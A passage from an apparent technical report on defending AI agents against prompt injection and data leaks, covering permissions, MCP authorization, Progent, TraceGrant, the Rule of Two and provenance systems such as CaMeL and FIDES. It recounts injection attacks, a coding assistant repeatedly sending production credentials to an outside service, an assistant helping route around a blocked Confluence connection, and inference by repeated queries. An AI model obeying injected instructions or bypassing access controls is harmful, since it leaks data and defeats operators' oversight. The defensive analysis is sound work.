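System cards measure how a model responds to attacks, but not how often it will encounter them. In a study published in April 2026, Google looked for injected instructions on the public web using Common Crawl, an archive that captures between two and three billion pages a month. The researchers searched for known patterns, used Gemini to classify the matches, and had people review the results. Many of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection.

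The genuine instructions included pranks, requests to add context to summaries, attempts to keep AI agents away, and attempts to make assistants promote a business. Google also found a few that aimed to steal data, and some that tried to delete the user's files. Most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published.

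Google's scan found that the number of malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the totals, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600, and nobody can use it to calculate how likely an assistant is to encounter an attack. The scan would also have missed unfamiliar patterns and most social media. It did not cover private email, through which the EchoLeak attack would have arrived.

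Most of the other public evidence comes from researchers attacking systems to test them. AppOmni used accounts it had created, and Microsoft knew of no customers harmed by EchoLeak. In June, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed another Copilot flaw that could have exposed information. In August, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) described new demonstration attacks on Copilot and Grok. The attack on Grok still worked when the article appeared, although xAI had known about it since June.

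The demonstrations show that such attacks can succeed against products in everyday use, but not that criminals often use them. The lack of known victims is only weak evidence of safety, because stealing a record leaves the original in place and its owner may never notice. Google plausibly forecasts that attacks will become more frequent and more sophisticated as agents gain abilities and attackers automate their work.

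An operator therefore has to weigh a serious harm without knowing how often it occurs. For the recruiting company, the theft of salary data would be damaging even if it happened once, which justifies limits on what the assistant can read and send. It is probably more likely that an applicant would try to improve her own ranking. This takes little skill, she has an obvious motive, and Google has found businesses doing something similar on their websites.

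## Permissions: deciding outside the model what each tool call may do

An operator can make the assistant less likely to email salaries to outsiders by forbidding it in the system prompt, but having the email tool refuse outside addresses makes such a breach impossible through that tool.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, measured the effect of giving agents written rules. They gave agents 71 tasks in simulated versions of ServiceNow and Jira, two systems for tracking work. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Some received only a short description of their role and tools, while others also received six rules on handling protected data. The last column of the table shows the results of adding a policy system outside the model, which is described later in this section.

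| Share of runs in which | No rules | Six rules in the prompt | Six rules and outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data entered the model's input | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| The answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| The agent completed a forbidden change | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |

With the six rules, the agents revealed much less in their answers, but they still completed about two thirds as many forbidden changes as before. The first row is a poor measure of whether the agents followed the rules, because the tools returned whole records and even a careful agent could receive protected fields along with the ones it needed. These rates also don't apply to ordinary office work, because the researchers chose mostly tasks in which some rule should take effect, and in 20 of the 71 tasks another model kept rewording its requests to get at the data.

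### Least privilege, delegation and default denial

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs. An assistant summarising a letter needs only the letter, so it should have no access to the staff database or to email during that task. Delegated authority is authority that a person lends to a program. A recruiter who is allowed to look up which team someone worked in can let the assistant do it for her, but she can't give it access to salaries she isn't allowed to see. Default denial means that a call goes through only if a rule allows it. If the rules instead list only what is forbidden, the model can use a newly installed tool freely until somebody writes a rule restricting it.

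Delegation limits the confused-deputy problem because the assistant has no authority beyond the user's. Instructions in an applicant's letter could still lead the assistant to misuse the recruiter's rights.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an incident, published by the security company NordLayer, that shows what can happen without least privilege. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review some software changes, and the project's instructions directed it to an access token in a configuration file that also contained production passwords and credentials for a personnel system. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time it sent the contents to an outside AI service. When it found a copy of the project without the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs share, often including passwords). The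 task required only one credential, and the model never needed to read it, because the application can attach a credential to a call after the model has written the call.

### How a user's rights travel with a tool call

MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give an application limited access without sharing their password. The July edition (Model Context Protocol, 2026) assigns three roles. The MCP server protects the data, the client requests it on someone's behalf, and an authorization server issues access tokens, which are credentials that carry limited permission.

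1. The client sends a request without a token. The database's MCP server refuses it and tells the client how to find the authorization server. It should also list the scopes, or named permissions, that the request needs, such as reading team names.
2. The client sends the recruiter to the authorization server, where she logs in and consents. The client must specify which MCP server the token is for, and it should request only the scopes it needs.
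3. The authorization server issues the token, and the client attaches it to every request.
4. The MCP server must refuse an expired token or one meant for a different server. It then checks whether the scopes cover the request.
5. If they don't, the server should reply with the scopes that the operation requires. The client can ask the recruiter to authorise those as well, which the specification calls step-up authorization.
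6. If the MCP server itself needs data from another service, it must not pass the recruiter's token on. It has to obtain a separate one.

Each token must be tied to one server because the assistant connects to servers with different owners. Otherwise, the scoring vendor could use a token it received from the recruiter's client to read the staff database. The July edition also tightened the rules on authorization servers. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a client must keep the credentials it gets from each authorization server separate and register again if the server changes. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the client must also check the authorization server's identity whenever the reply includes it. This helps stop the client from sending a login code to the wrong place.

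The Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorization rules have several gaps that operators need to close themselves. Authorization is optional, so a server can comply with the protocol and accept requests from anyone. Under the rules, servers that communicate with the client through a local process should take their credentials from the environment, which is where the coding assistant in NordLayer's report found its extra passwords. Servers must reject expired tokens, but the rules set no maximum lifetime, so an operator that wants a stolen token to be useless within minutes has to configure a short lifetime.

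Step-up authorization also works partly against least privilege. When a client asks for more access, it requests the new scopes together with all its earlier ones, so it doesn't lose permissions it may need again. Access therefore tends to grow during a long conversation. The operator can reduce it by starting each task with a new authorization.

Even a well-chosen token shows only that the recruiter may read certain data. It does not show that the operator wants an AI system to read the data for her, or that the request relates to her task.

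### Effective access is what all three parties allow

The source owner, the operator and the user each have a say in what the assistant may do. Its effective access should be the intersection of their permissions, so it may do only what all three allow:

effective access = source owner's permissions ∩ operator's permissions ∩ user's permissions

Suppose the staff database has five records, numbered 1 to 5, with four fields each.

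| Party | Records | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel department (source owner) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Team, salary, reason for leaving |
| Company's AI team (for the operator) | 2, 3, 5 | Team, reason for leaving, home address |
| Recruiter (user) | 3, 4, 5 | Team, salary, home address |
| All three | 3 | Team |

The personnel department withholds record 5 because of a legal dispute and releases no home addresses to AI systems. The AI team limits the assistant to people who have applied for a current vacancy and excludes salaries. The recruiter covers only one office and has no clearance to read why people left. The assistant can therefore retrieve only one value for her, the team of person 3. It could retrieve twelve values through a shared account with access to everything the personnel department releases.

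The same rule applies to actions. If the personnel department lets the assistant read records and add notes, the AI team lets it read and correct them, and the recruiter may do all three, the assistant can only read them. The recruiter can still look up person 3's salary by logging in to the database herself, because the AI team's limits apply only to the assistant.

The company can intersect the records and the fields separately here because each party allows the same fields in all its records. If the recruiter could see salaries in record 3 but not in record 4, the company would have to compare permissions for each value.

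The intersection can be too strict. Another recruiter may have no right to see salaries but still need to know whether the pay an applicant requests is in line with the team's. The personnel department could provide a separate tool that answers only yes or no, though someone could work out the salaries by asking it many questions.

### A ceiling set by the source owner

Millstone and colleagues designed a system around a similar rule, which they call out-of-band policy enforcement. A proxy, which is software that relays traffic, sits between the agent and the data source. A connector translates each call into named actions, records and fields that rules can refer to. The data owner's policy sets the maximum access, and the agent policy can only narrow it. The platform that runs the agent identifies the calling agent to the proxy, so the model cannot escape the narrower policy by claiming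 to be another agent.

1. The proxy permits, denies or holds the call. Every call starts as denied, and only the owner's policy can make it eligible. The agent policy can still turn a permit into a hold or a denial.
2. The proxy narrows the request. If the owner allows at most 50 records and the agent policy at most 10, the limit is 10.
3. The source runs the request with a credential that the proxy keeps from the agent.
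4. The proxy removes records that either policy excludes, then forbidden fields, and finally masks sensitive text in what remains. Only this version enters the model's input.

If A(S) is everything the owner's policy S allows, and A(S, P) is what remains after adding the agent policy P, the design ensures that

A(S, P) ⊆ A(S).

This holds because the proxy combines restrictions by taking the stricter result, such as the lower limit or only the fields that both policies permit. Adding a restriction therefore never gives the agent more access, and the order of the rules does not matter. The proof assumes that every call passes through the proxy and that the connector describes the data correctly. The proxy also can't correct an owner's policy that allows too much. The design has no separate layer for the user's rights, so a company that wants to enforce them has to build them into the credential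 or one of the policies.

Filtering happens before data reaches the model because a salary, for example, can leak in several ways once it is in the model's input. Fu, a researcher quoted by LeadDev, argues for filtering by the user's role at this point, because models struggle to apply fine-grained rules about who may learn what.

The evaluation ran 71 tasks three times on each of 17 combinations of model and set-up, for a total of 3,621 runs. A run failed if any of the three events in the opening table occurred. With the six rules in the prompt, the failure rate was 57.6% without the proxy and 0.2% with it. Because some scenarios had many more tasks than others, the researchers also estimated the reduction with every scenario weighted equally. It was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). When another model kept pressing the agents for protected data, 173 of 231 completed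 runs failed without the proxy and 2 of 227 with it.

In a further test on Claude Sonnet, a second model reviewed the agent's messages instead, and 58.6% of runs still failed. But the design of this comparison favours the proxy, because protected data counts as a failure once it enters the input, and a reviewer of finished messages cannot prevent that. If an operator cares only about what the answer discloses word for word, the proxy's improvement over written rules is smaller, from 3.7% to 0.2%.

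The proxy also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed from 79.1% to 60.9%. Agents could not complete twelve of the tasks because the policies denied or held the main request. These twelve account for about 13 of the 18 percentage points lost, if agents without the proxy completed them at their average rate. The other 5 points or so would then come from permitted work.

All the researchers work for Redpanda Data, a company that runs a production version of the system. They chose the tasks, wrote the policies, and used language models to judge whether the work was useful. They tested a simplified prototype on simulated services, so the results are weak evidence of speed or reliability in a real company. They published the prototype and report their errors, including a fault in the simulated database that affected 116 runs of the main comparison. Excluding those runs barely changed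 the estimate.

Two practical problems would remain. To remove a field, the proxy has to know which fields a tool returns, and most MCP tools do not declare them. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers, of which 234 declared their fields. Filtering can also mislead the model. If the proxy hides an applicant's old staff record, the assistant may tell the recruiter that the applicant never worked there. A notice that some records are hidden would prevent this mistake but might reveal that such a record exists.

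### Progent: rules written for each task

The owner's ceiling and the agent policy stay the same from task to task, so they usually allow more than any one task needs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy engine with rules for the task at hand. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow email only to a particular manager. Progent checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither. By default, it then returns an error to the model, which can try another way to finish the task.

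A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request, before it has read any outside text. It may propose changes as the task proceeds, and some of those proposals could come from an attacker's instructions. Progent therefore compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′ and applies the change automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

where A is again the set of calls that a policy allows. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If there is one, the change is an expansion and needs approval.

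Suppose a recruiter asks the assistant to forward an application to whoever manages the analysts. The initial policy allows only a staff-database lookup. The assistant then needs to send email, which expands the policy, so someone has to approve it. Once the database has returned the manager's address, Progent can restrict email to that address without approval, because this only narrows the policy. If a passage in the application then makes the model propose emailing the applicant, allowing that would expand the policy again, so the call stays blocked unless someone approves it.

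On AgentDojo, the test of injected instructions described earlier, Progent reduced the attack success rate for GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), a similar test with attack tools in ten fields of work, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining ASB attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. When people who knew which tools to trust wrote the rules, the rate fell to zero.

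The researchers set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, simulating a careless user, so these results do not test the solver's main safeguard. The low attack rates therefore came mostly from the language model, which wrote narrow policies and rarely proposed what the attacker wanted. The initial policy alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policies and the expansions, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the review need not take much time.

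*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people often get wrong, and that malicious tool results may lead an update to relax the rules. The solver prevents such updates only if somebody rejects the bad expansions of permissions. Progent also does not stop attacks that use only permitted calls, such as a letter that persuades the assistant to recommend the letter's author. In the AgentDojo test, the policies allowed all read-only tools considered non-sensitive, so the low attack rate does not show that Progent keeps confidential records out of the model's input.

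### TraceGrant: permissions that follow the task

A call can be safe at one point in a task and wrong at another. The assistant should send the application to the manager only once, and only after the database has returned her address. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a record of the task's progress to the permission check.

Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a contract with four parts. For the forwarded application, they could be:

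- **May:** one email with the application attached, to an internal address.
- **Must:** look up the manager first, then send the email.
- **Bind:** the recipient must come from the manager field of the analysts' record in the staff database.
- **Verify:** the mail server must report that it sent the message to that address.

Fixed code checks the contract for gaps and contradictions. A ledger then records which steps are complete and how many calls are left. When the agent requests the email, the policy engine checks that the step is due, that the address comes from the required field, and that calls remain. It then issues a single-use permit for that exact call. An address from the applicant's letter would fail, because the contract does not allow letters as a source for the recipient. If the address has no valid source yet, the engine reports what is missing so the agent can look it up.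 The agent can't report the task as finished until the ledger shows every required step as verified.

Liao and colleagues compared several defences on the same tasks, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model.

| Test and defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, none | 85.3% | 73.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentDojo, Progent | 73.6% | 60.6% | 1.5% |
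| AgentDojo, TraceGrant | 80.7% | 77.3% | 0% |
| ASB, none | 84.0% | 42.0% | 85.0% |
| ASB, Progent | 78.3% | 68.5% | 4.0% |
| ASB, TraceGrant | 80.5% | 83.0% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues had reported that Progent maintained the agent's usefulness on AgentDojo, but when Liao and colleagues tested it, usefulness fell by almost 12 points even without an attack. They used Progent's official code, but they were testing a competitor to their own system, and a different model may need different settings. An operator should measure this loss on its own tasks.

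No attacks succeeded against TraceGrant in 949 cases on AgentDojo and 400 on ASB, and the result was the same with three other models. These results are weaker evidence that its individual parts work. Even when the researchers switched off the checks on each call, only 0.76% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded, because the model rarely attempted the attacker's action. They therefore submitted 82 improper calls directly to the policy engine, which rejected all of them with the checks on and allowed 88.6% with the checks off. This test is better evidence that the checks work, because it doesn't depend on the model following an attacker's instructions.

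On AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, five contracts were too strict and none were too permissive compared with human-written ones. AgentDojo's requests are fairly specific, however, and an instruction such as "deal with these applications" would require the compiler to infer much more. TraceGrant also assumes that the data it relies on is authentic. If an attacker could change the manager's address in the staff database, the email would pass every check. TraceGrant is not designed to keep confidential text out of an authorised message, so the assistant could still disclose a salary in an email it was allowed to send.

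### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An operator can restrict which abilities an agent has at the same time, instead of checking individual calls. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions behind attacks such as EchoLeak: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak data whenever it obeys an injected instruction, and no one can yet guarantee that an agent won't obey one. Removing any of the three conditions prevents this attack. Millstone and colleagues add that the same combination can leak data without an attacker, if the agent reads a secret with one tool and passes it on with another while doing its job.

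In 2025, Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule called the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. A task that needs all three requires supervision, such as human approval. The last property is broader than Willison's, since deleting a record or rejecting an applicant counts even if no data leaves the company.

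Under the Rule of Two, the recruiting company could divide the assistant's unsupervised work into three kinds of session.

| Session | Untrusted text | Private data | Changes or outside messages | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare applications with staff records | Yes | Yes | No | Reply to applicants or search the web |
| Answer applicants | Yes | No | Yes | Consult staff records |
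| Write to staff about their pay | No | Yes | Yes | Read applications or web pages |

The rule excludes some of the most useful tasks, such as reading an applicant's question about her previous employment with the company, checking her record and replying. Web search alone has two of the properties, because it brings in pages by unknown authors and sends search terms out. An unsupervised session with web search therefore can't also use the staff database.

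Splitting the work helps only if the sessions stay separate. A summary that the assistant writes in one session and reads in the next may carry an injected instruction, unless labels record where the text came from. A session with only two of the properties can also do harm. One that reads letters and sends replies cannot leak salaries, but one applicant's letter might make it reject the other applicants. The rule therefore works best as a quick check on a design, before the operator writes more detailed permissions.

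### Rules that are hard to write down

Writing these policies requires knowledge held by different people. The personnel department knows which fields are sensitive, the AI team knows what the tools do, and the recruiter knows what today's task requires. A language model can draft rules for each task faster than any of them, but it doesn't have the authority to decide who should see salaries. So it makes sense for the source owner and the operator to write the lasting limits, and for a model to propose only narrower rules within them. Progent supports this arrangement with fixed policies that the task rules cannot override.

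Some rules become enforceable if the company changes the tools. "Reject nobody until a person has reviewed the case" cannot be enforced through an ordinary email tool, which has no field for a review. The company could stop the assistant from sending rejections by general email and provide a separate rejection tool that requires a review number. The policy engine could then check that a recruiter created this review for the same applicant, but not whether she read the application carefully.

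Other rules lose some of their meaning when a company makes them exact. "Do not contact applicants too often" might become a limit of three emails a week, which would block a fourth message correcting the time of an interview. The equal treatment rule can't become a condition on a single call because it covers many decisions. Permissions can support it only indirectly, for instance by keeping applicants' ages out of the model's input.

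A series of permitted calls can also do harm. In one of the Millstone tests, the proxy hid a column of email addresses, but the agent could still filter the records by that column and count the results. It found two addresses containing "@partner", one containing "yara" and one containing "singh". Every query was allowed, and together they disclosed part of what the proxy was hiding. The yes-or-no salary tool has the same weakness. A recruiter could find any salary below 128,000 to within a thousand in seven questions by halving the range each time.

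A call budget like TraceGrant's would limit such questions within one task, but the recruiter could start another task the next day. The personnel department would have to count each user's questions over a longer period, or answer only about large groups. Millstone and colleagues suggested similar remedies, including less precise counts and limits based on past queries, but did not test them.

### A restriction on only one of two connections

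A permission check controls only the access route it is on. In the other incident that NordLayer published, according to TechRadar, an employee wanted an AI assistant to retrieve pages from Confluence, his company's documentation system, but the company's MCP connection appeared to block access. He asked whether he could instead use an API token, a credential that lets software connect to Confluence directly, and the assistant confirmed that it worked.

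NordLayer sells security products and observed the incident through its own monitoring tool, so it has an interest in publicizing such cases. Its report does not establish how common they are or whether the employee was entitled to read the pages himself. If he was, Confluence may have worked as its owner intended, and only the operator's rule about what the AI system could read was broken. The direct connection would then have enforced the source owner's and the user's permissions but left the operator's out of the intersection.

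Telling the assistant about the rule might have prevented this, but a prompt is again the weaker safeguard. The company could restrict who may create API tokens, or have Confluence refuse requests from AI tools that do not come through the approved connection. TechRadar also recommends that companies give staff approved ways to reach data rather than rely only on restrictions that employees might get around. Similarly, if recruiters at the recruiting company can create their own tokens for its staff database, an assistant that uses one will bypass every filter on the MCP connection unless the database applies the same limits.

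## Provenance tracking: recording where data came from and limiting its use

TraceGrant requires certain values, such as an email address, to come from a named source. Provenance tracking applies the same idea to all the data in a run. Software labels each piece of data, updates the labels as the system combines and rewrites the data, and checks them before executing a tool call.

### Origin and derivation

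Provenance can mean a document's origin, including who wrote it, who published it and whether anyone has changed it since. It can also mean the derivation of a value within one run, which is the inputs and steps that produced it. When the assistant writes that an analyst earned 62,000, the figure originates with the personnel department, while the sentence derives from that figure, the recruiter's question and anything else the model had read by then.

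Signed content credentials record a file's origin. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies, publishes a common standard for them. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, and signs it together with statements about the file's author and editing history. Anyone can verify that the holder of a particular key signed those statements and that the file has not changed since. The signature does not prove that the statements are true or that the signer was authorized to use the key. A missing credential also proves little, because most documents never had one and anyone can remove one.

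A credential on an application letter could therefore confirm who sent it, but the letter might still contain an injected instruction. The signature also stops being useful once a model summarises the letter, because it covers only the original file. From then on, the system needs a record of how any new text was derived from the letter.

Somebody has to assign the first label when data enters the system. The source owner is best placed to list who may read a record, and the operator is best placed to decide whose text may influence the assistant's actions. In practice, software often assigns these labels by guesswork. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) infers the permitted readers of an email from its sender and recipients, and acknowledges that the email may have been shared more widely. A supplier's labels need the same caution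 as its tool annotations. If the scoring vendor's server marks its results as trusted, the operator still has to decide whether to accept that.

### How labels combine

The mathematics comes from Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). A lattice is a set of labels, some more restrictive than others, in which any two labels have a join (written ⊔), the least restrictive label that imposes the restrictions of both.

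In the version that Costa and colleagues use, a label has two parts. Let t be 1 for trusted data and 0 for untrusted data, and let R be the set of people who may read it. Data derived from two inputs then has the label

(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (min(t₁, t₂), R₁ ∩ R₂).

When software combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both inputs are, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. The order in which data is combined does not matter, so software can keep one label for a whole conversation and update it whenever new data arrives. Ordinary processing can make the label more restrictive but never less. "Trusted" here means that the data may influence what the system does, not that it is accurate.

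Suppose a recruiter asks the assistant to summarise an application, compare the applicant's requested pay with the team's, and email the result to the team's manager. The inputs might have these labels:

| Data | Trusted | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter's request | Yes | Everyone |
| Manager's address, from the staff database | Yes | All staff |
| Application letter | No | Applicant, recruiter, manager |
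| Team's salaries | Yes | Manager, personnel officer |

The text of the email derives from the letter and the salaries, so it is untrusted and only the manager may read it. Before sending it, the policy engine checks two conditions:

t(address) = 1 and recipients ⊆ R(text).

The address from the database meets both conditions. An address that the assistant took from the letter fails the first. If the recruiter types the applicant's own address, it meets the first condition but not the second, because the applicant is not allowed to read salaries. The text can be untrusted, because the recruiter asked for a summary of the applicant's letter.

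The recruiter is not allowed to read the finished text either, so the assistant should not show it to her. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default and check only tool calls, but their design can also check answers. An operator whose users have different clearances would need that option.

With simple tracking, if the model reads the letter before it writes the tool call, everything in the call inherits the letter's label, including a correct address, so the policy engine blocks a legitimate email. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, try to avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

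### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which builds on Willison's proposal to have one model plan and another read. CaMeL would handle the recruiter's request in four steps.

1. A planning model receives the request but no outside data. It writes a short program that looks up the manager, reads the letter, fetches the salaries, produces a comparison and emails it.
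2. An interpreter, software that executes the program one instruction at a time, records which earlier values each new value came from.
3. When the program needs something from free text, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which has no tools. The quarantined model's summary becomes a value in the program, and the planning model does not read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against the operator's policy.

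An instruction in the letter can distort the summary but cannot add a step to a program that already exists. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in AI agents, describes this as isolating control flow (the order of the steps) from data flow (the values that pass through them).

The planning model must therefore write a program that covers every case in advance. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) point out in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* that CaMeL has a lower success rate because it doesn't let an agent look at a result and then plan its next steps. If the staff database lists two managers for the team and the program has no instruction for that case, the assistant can't work out which one the recruiter meant.

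Two later studies ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, the test of injected instructions described earlier, and got very different results. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL stopped every attack on five models but, with GPT-4o-mini, cut the share of completed tasks from 59.8% to 30.9%. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and reported results for the most successful group of attacks on each.

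| Model in the PACE study | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 62.6% | 35.1% | 48.0% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.7% | 60.0% | 99.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 73.8% | 57.0% | 100% | 36.1% |

Both teams were testing a competitor to their own system, and they used different models, attacks and ways of counting. Such reruns can also go wrong. In the PACE study, attacks on WASP, a test for web agents, succeeded more often with FIDES than with no defence on all three models, which suggests that the set-up may not have suited FIDES. Both studies found that CaMeL considerably reduces usefulness, but they don't settle how much protection it gives with current models.

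### FIDES: hiding data until the agent needs it

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, lets the agent plan as it goes. It keeps a running label on the conversation, and when a tool returns data with a more restrictive label, it stores that data in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. In the recruiting example, the model would receive the manager's address in full but only a name such as "letter_1" for the letter. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents when it executes the call. The conversation stays trusted because the model never reads the letter.

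If the agent needs to know something about the letter, it can ask an isolated model without tools, which stores its answer in another variable. The planning model can also open a variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label, which may rule out later actions.

FIDES can limit the damage from opening a variable by restricting the form of the answer. In constrained extraction, the software prevents the isolated model from generating anything except a value of a specified type, such as yes or no. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight actions at most three. FIDES adds the type to the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text. One bit cannot carry an injected instruction, but the letter's author may still be able to determine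 which answer comes back.

Costa and colleagues also prove which rules this kind of tracking can enforce: safety properties (the "this bad thing never happens" rules described earlier) and a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. Explicit secrecy means that for any fixed sequence of steps, changing the secret data doesn't change the values an outsider can observe. An outsider may still learn something about the secret from which sequence of steps took place. Non-interference would prevent that too, but enforcing it would mean blocking almost every publicly visible action after the agent has used a secret.

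Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of successful attacks, counted after the researchers reviewed AgentDojo's verdicts by hand.

| Set-up | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
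| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no label checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The label checks stopped the attacks with or without hidden variables, but the variables helped the agent complete more tasks. FIDES, which uses them, completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four workplaces, compared with 42% for an ordinary agent under the same checks. The paper presents this 8-point gain as a main result, but an agent with no checks completed 84%, which is 34 points more than FIDES. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, the gain over the checked ordinary agent rose to 16 points. Stronger models may further reduce the loss in completed tasks, because many of GPT-4o's failures came from confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls.

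The zero in the last row depends on two favourable conditions. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if an AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive through wrongly labelled data. They also excluded attacks that changed only the text of an answer without altering the agent's actions or leaking data. An example for the recruiting company would be a letter that makes the assistant praise its author. FIDES uses more tokens (the text fragments that suppliers charge for) and takes longer, because each question to the isolated model adds a turn. The researchers had not tried to make it efficient.

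### Why labels spread

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) explains that any part of a language model's input may influence any part of its output. A cautious system therefore gives the output the combined label of everything the model read. If an assistant reads an untrusted web page and saves a note about it, every later answer that draws on the note is also labelled untrusted. The set of people allowed to read the output shrinks in the same way, until almost nobody may receive anything. This problem is known as label creep or taint explosion.

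An operator can slow the spread of sensitivity labels by dividing the work among several agents, each with its own memory. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much this helps in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They generated thousands of random tasks, each a set of interdependent tool calls, and marked some calls as sensitive. Any agent that received sensitive data kept the label from then on. They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or took place under one.

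Agents that could communicate directly did best. With four of 20 calls sensitive, the loss was about 5 percentage points higher than with direct links when all messages passed through a central coordinator, and about 3 points higher when the agents were connected in a ring. Using more agents also reduced the spread, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Grouping the sensitive tools on a few agents helped too, so a recruiting company could let only one agent use the salary data.

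Even the best arrangement did not eliminate the loss, because a task that needs sensitive data passes that data on to whatever depends on the task. The simulation's percentages are not rates of failed tasks, because it ran no language models and a tool call under a sensitive label does not always fail. Its conclusion that a useful system needs some way to relax labels still follows from the algebra, because labels can otherwise only become more restrictive.

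### Releasing restricted data

Relaxing the confidentiality part of a label is called declassification, and relaxing the trust part is called endorsement. The personnel department declassifies salaries when it publishes a team average, and a recruiter endorses an address when she confirms that it is right. The algebra doesn't determine when either is safe, so somebody with the necessary authority has to decide.

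GAAP, a system by Stanley and colleagues, pauses when a tool call would disclose a private item to a new party and asks the user for permission. Each answer covers one item and one recipient, and GAAP stores it for later tasks. In their evaluation, GAAP blocked every attempt to disclose data and lowered task success by at most 10%. It is meant for a personal assistant, whose user owns the data. A recruiter does not own her colleagues' salaries, so at the company GAAP would have to ask the personnel department instead. A stored answer also applies when a later task sends the same item to the same recipient for a different purpose, which the person who gave it may not have intended.

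Microsoft's *Information-flow control* (2026) gives a sample policy for chat messages. If the conversation contains only trusted data, the assistant may send a message even to people who aren't permitted to read the data, on the assumption that the user intended it. If the conversation contains untrusted data, the assistant may write only to permitted readers and must ask a person before writing to anyone else. This policy stops an injected instruction from triggering a leak, but it doesn't protect against a mistake by the model in a trusted conversation. A company that wants to prevent accidental leaks of salary data, for example, should apply the reader check in both cases.

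### Separate rules for each argument

Some needless blocking occurs because a monitor judges a whole tool call at once. Suppose the assistant emails a summary of a web page to the manager. The page should determine the text but never the recipient. A monitor that blocks any call with an untrusted argument will block this email, and one that allows untrusted arguments will also let the page supply an attacker's address. Fan and colleagues prove that any monitor making a single decision of this kind for the whole call must get one of the two cases wrong.

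The PACT system gives each argument in a tool call a role. A recipient or web address is a target, an executable instruction is a command, a password is a credential, and the body of a message is content. Other roles cover arguments that select an object or change how a tool behaves. Each role has a minimum trust level, and PACT checks every argument against the minimum for its role. When a value is derived from several sources, PACT records all of them and gives the value the trust level of the least trusted. PACT can also accept a certificate from an approved procedure, such as one that verifies an address, but the certificate applies only to a specified role.

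FIDES can check a call's arguments separately, for example by requiring a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message, so Fan and colleagues' description of it as judging whole calls is not quite right. However, the general policies in its AgentDojo test did not check arguments separately. PACT's main addition is a method for assigning roles and trust requirements automatically.

PACT made no mistakes in 17 constructed scenarios where the researchers supplied the correct provenance. On AgentDojo, it had to infer roles and origins itself, and the results with three of the five models were as follows.

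| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, PACT |
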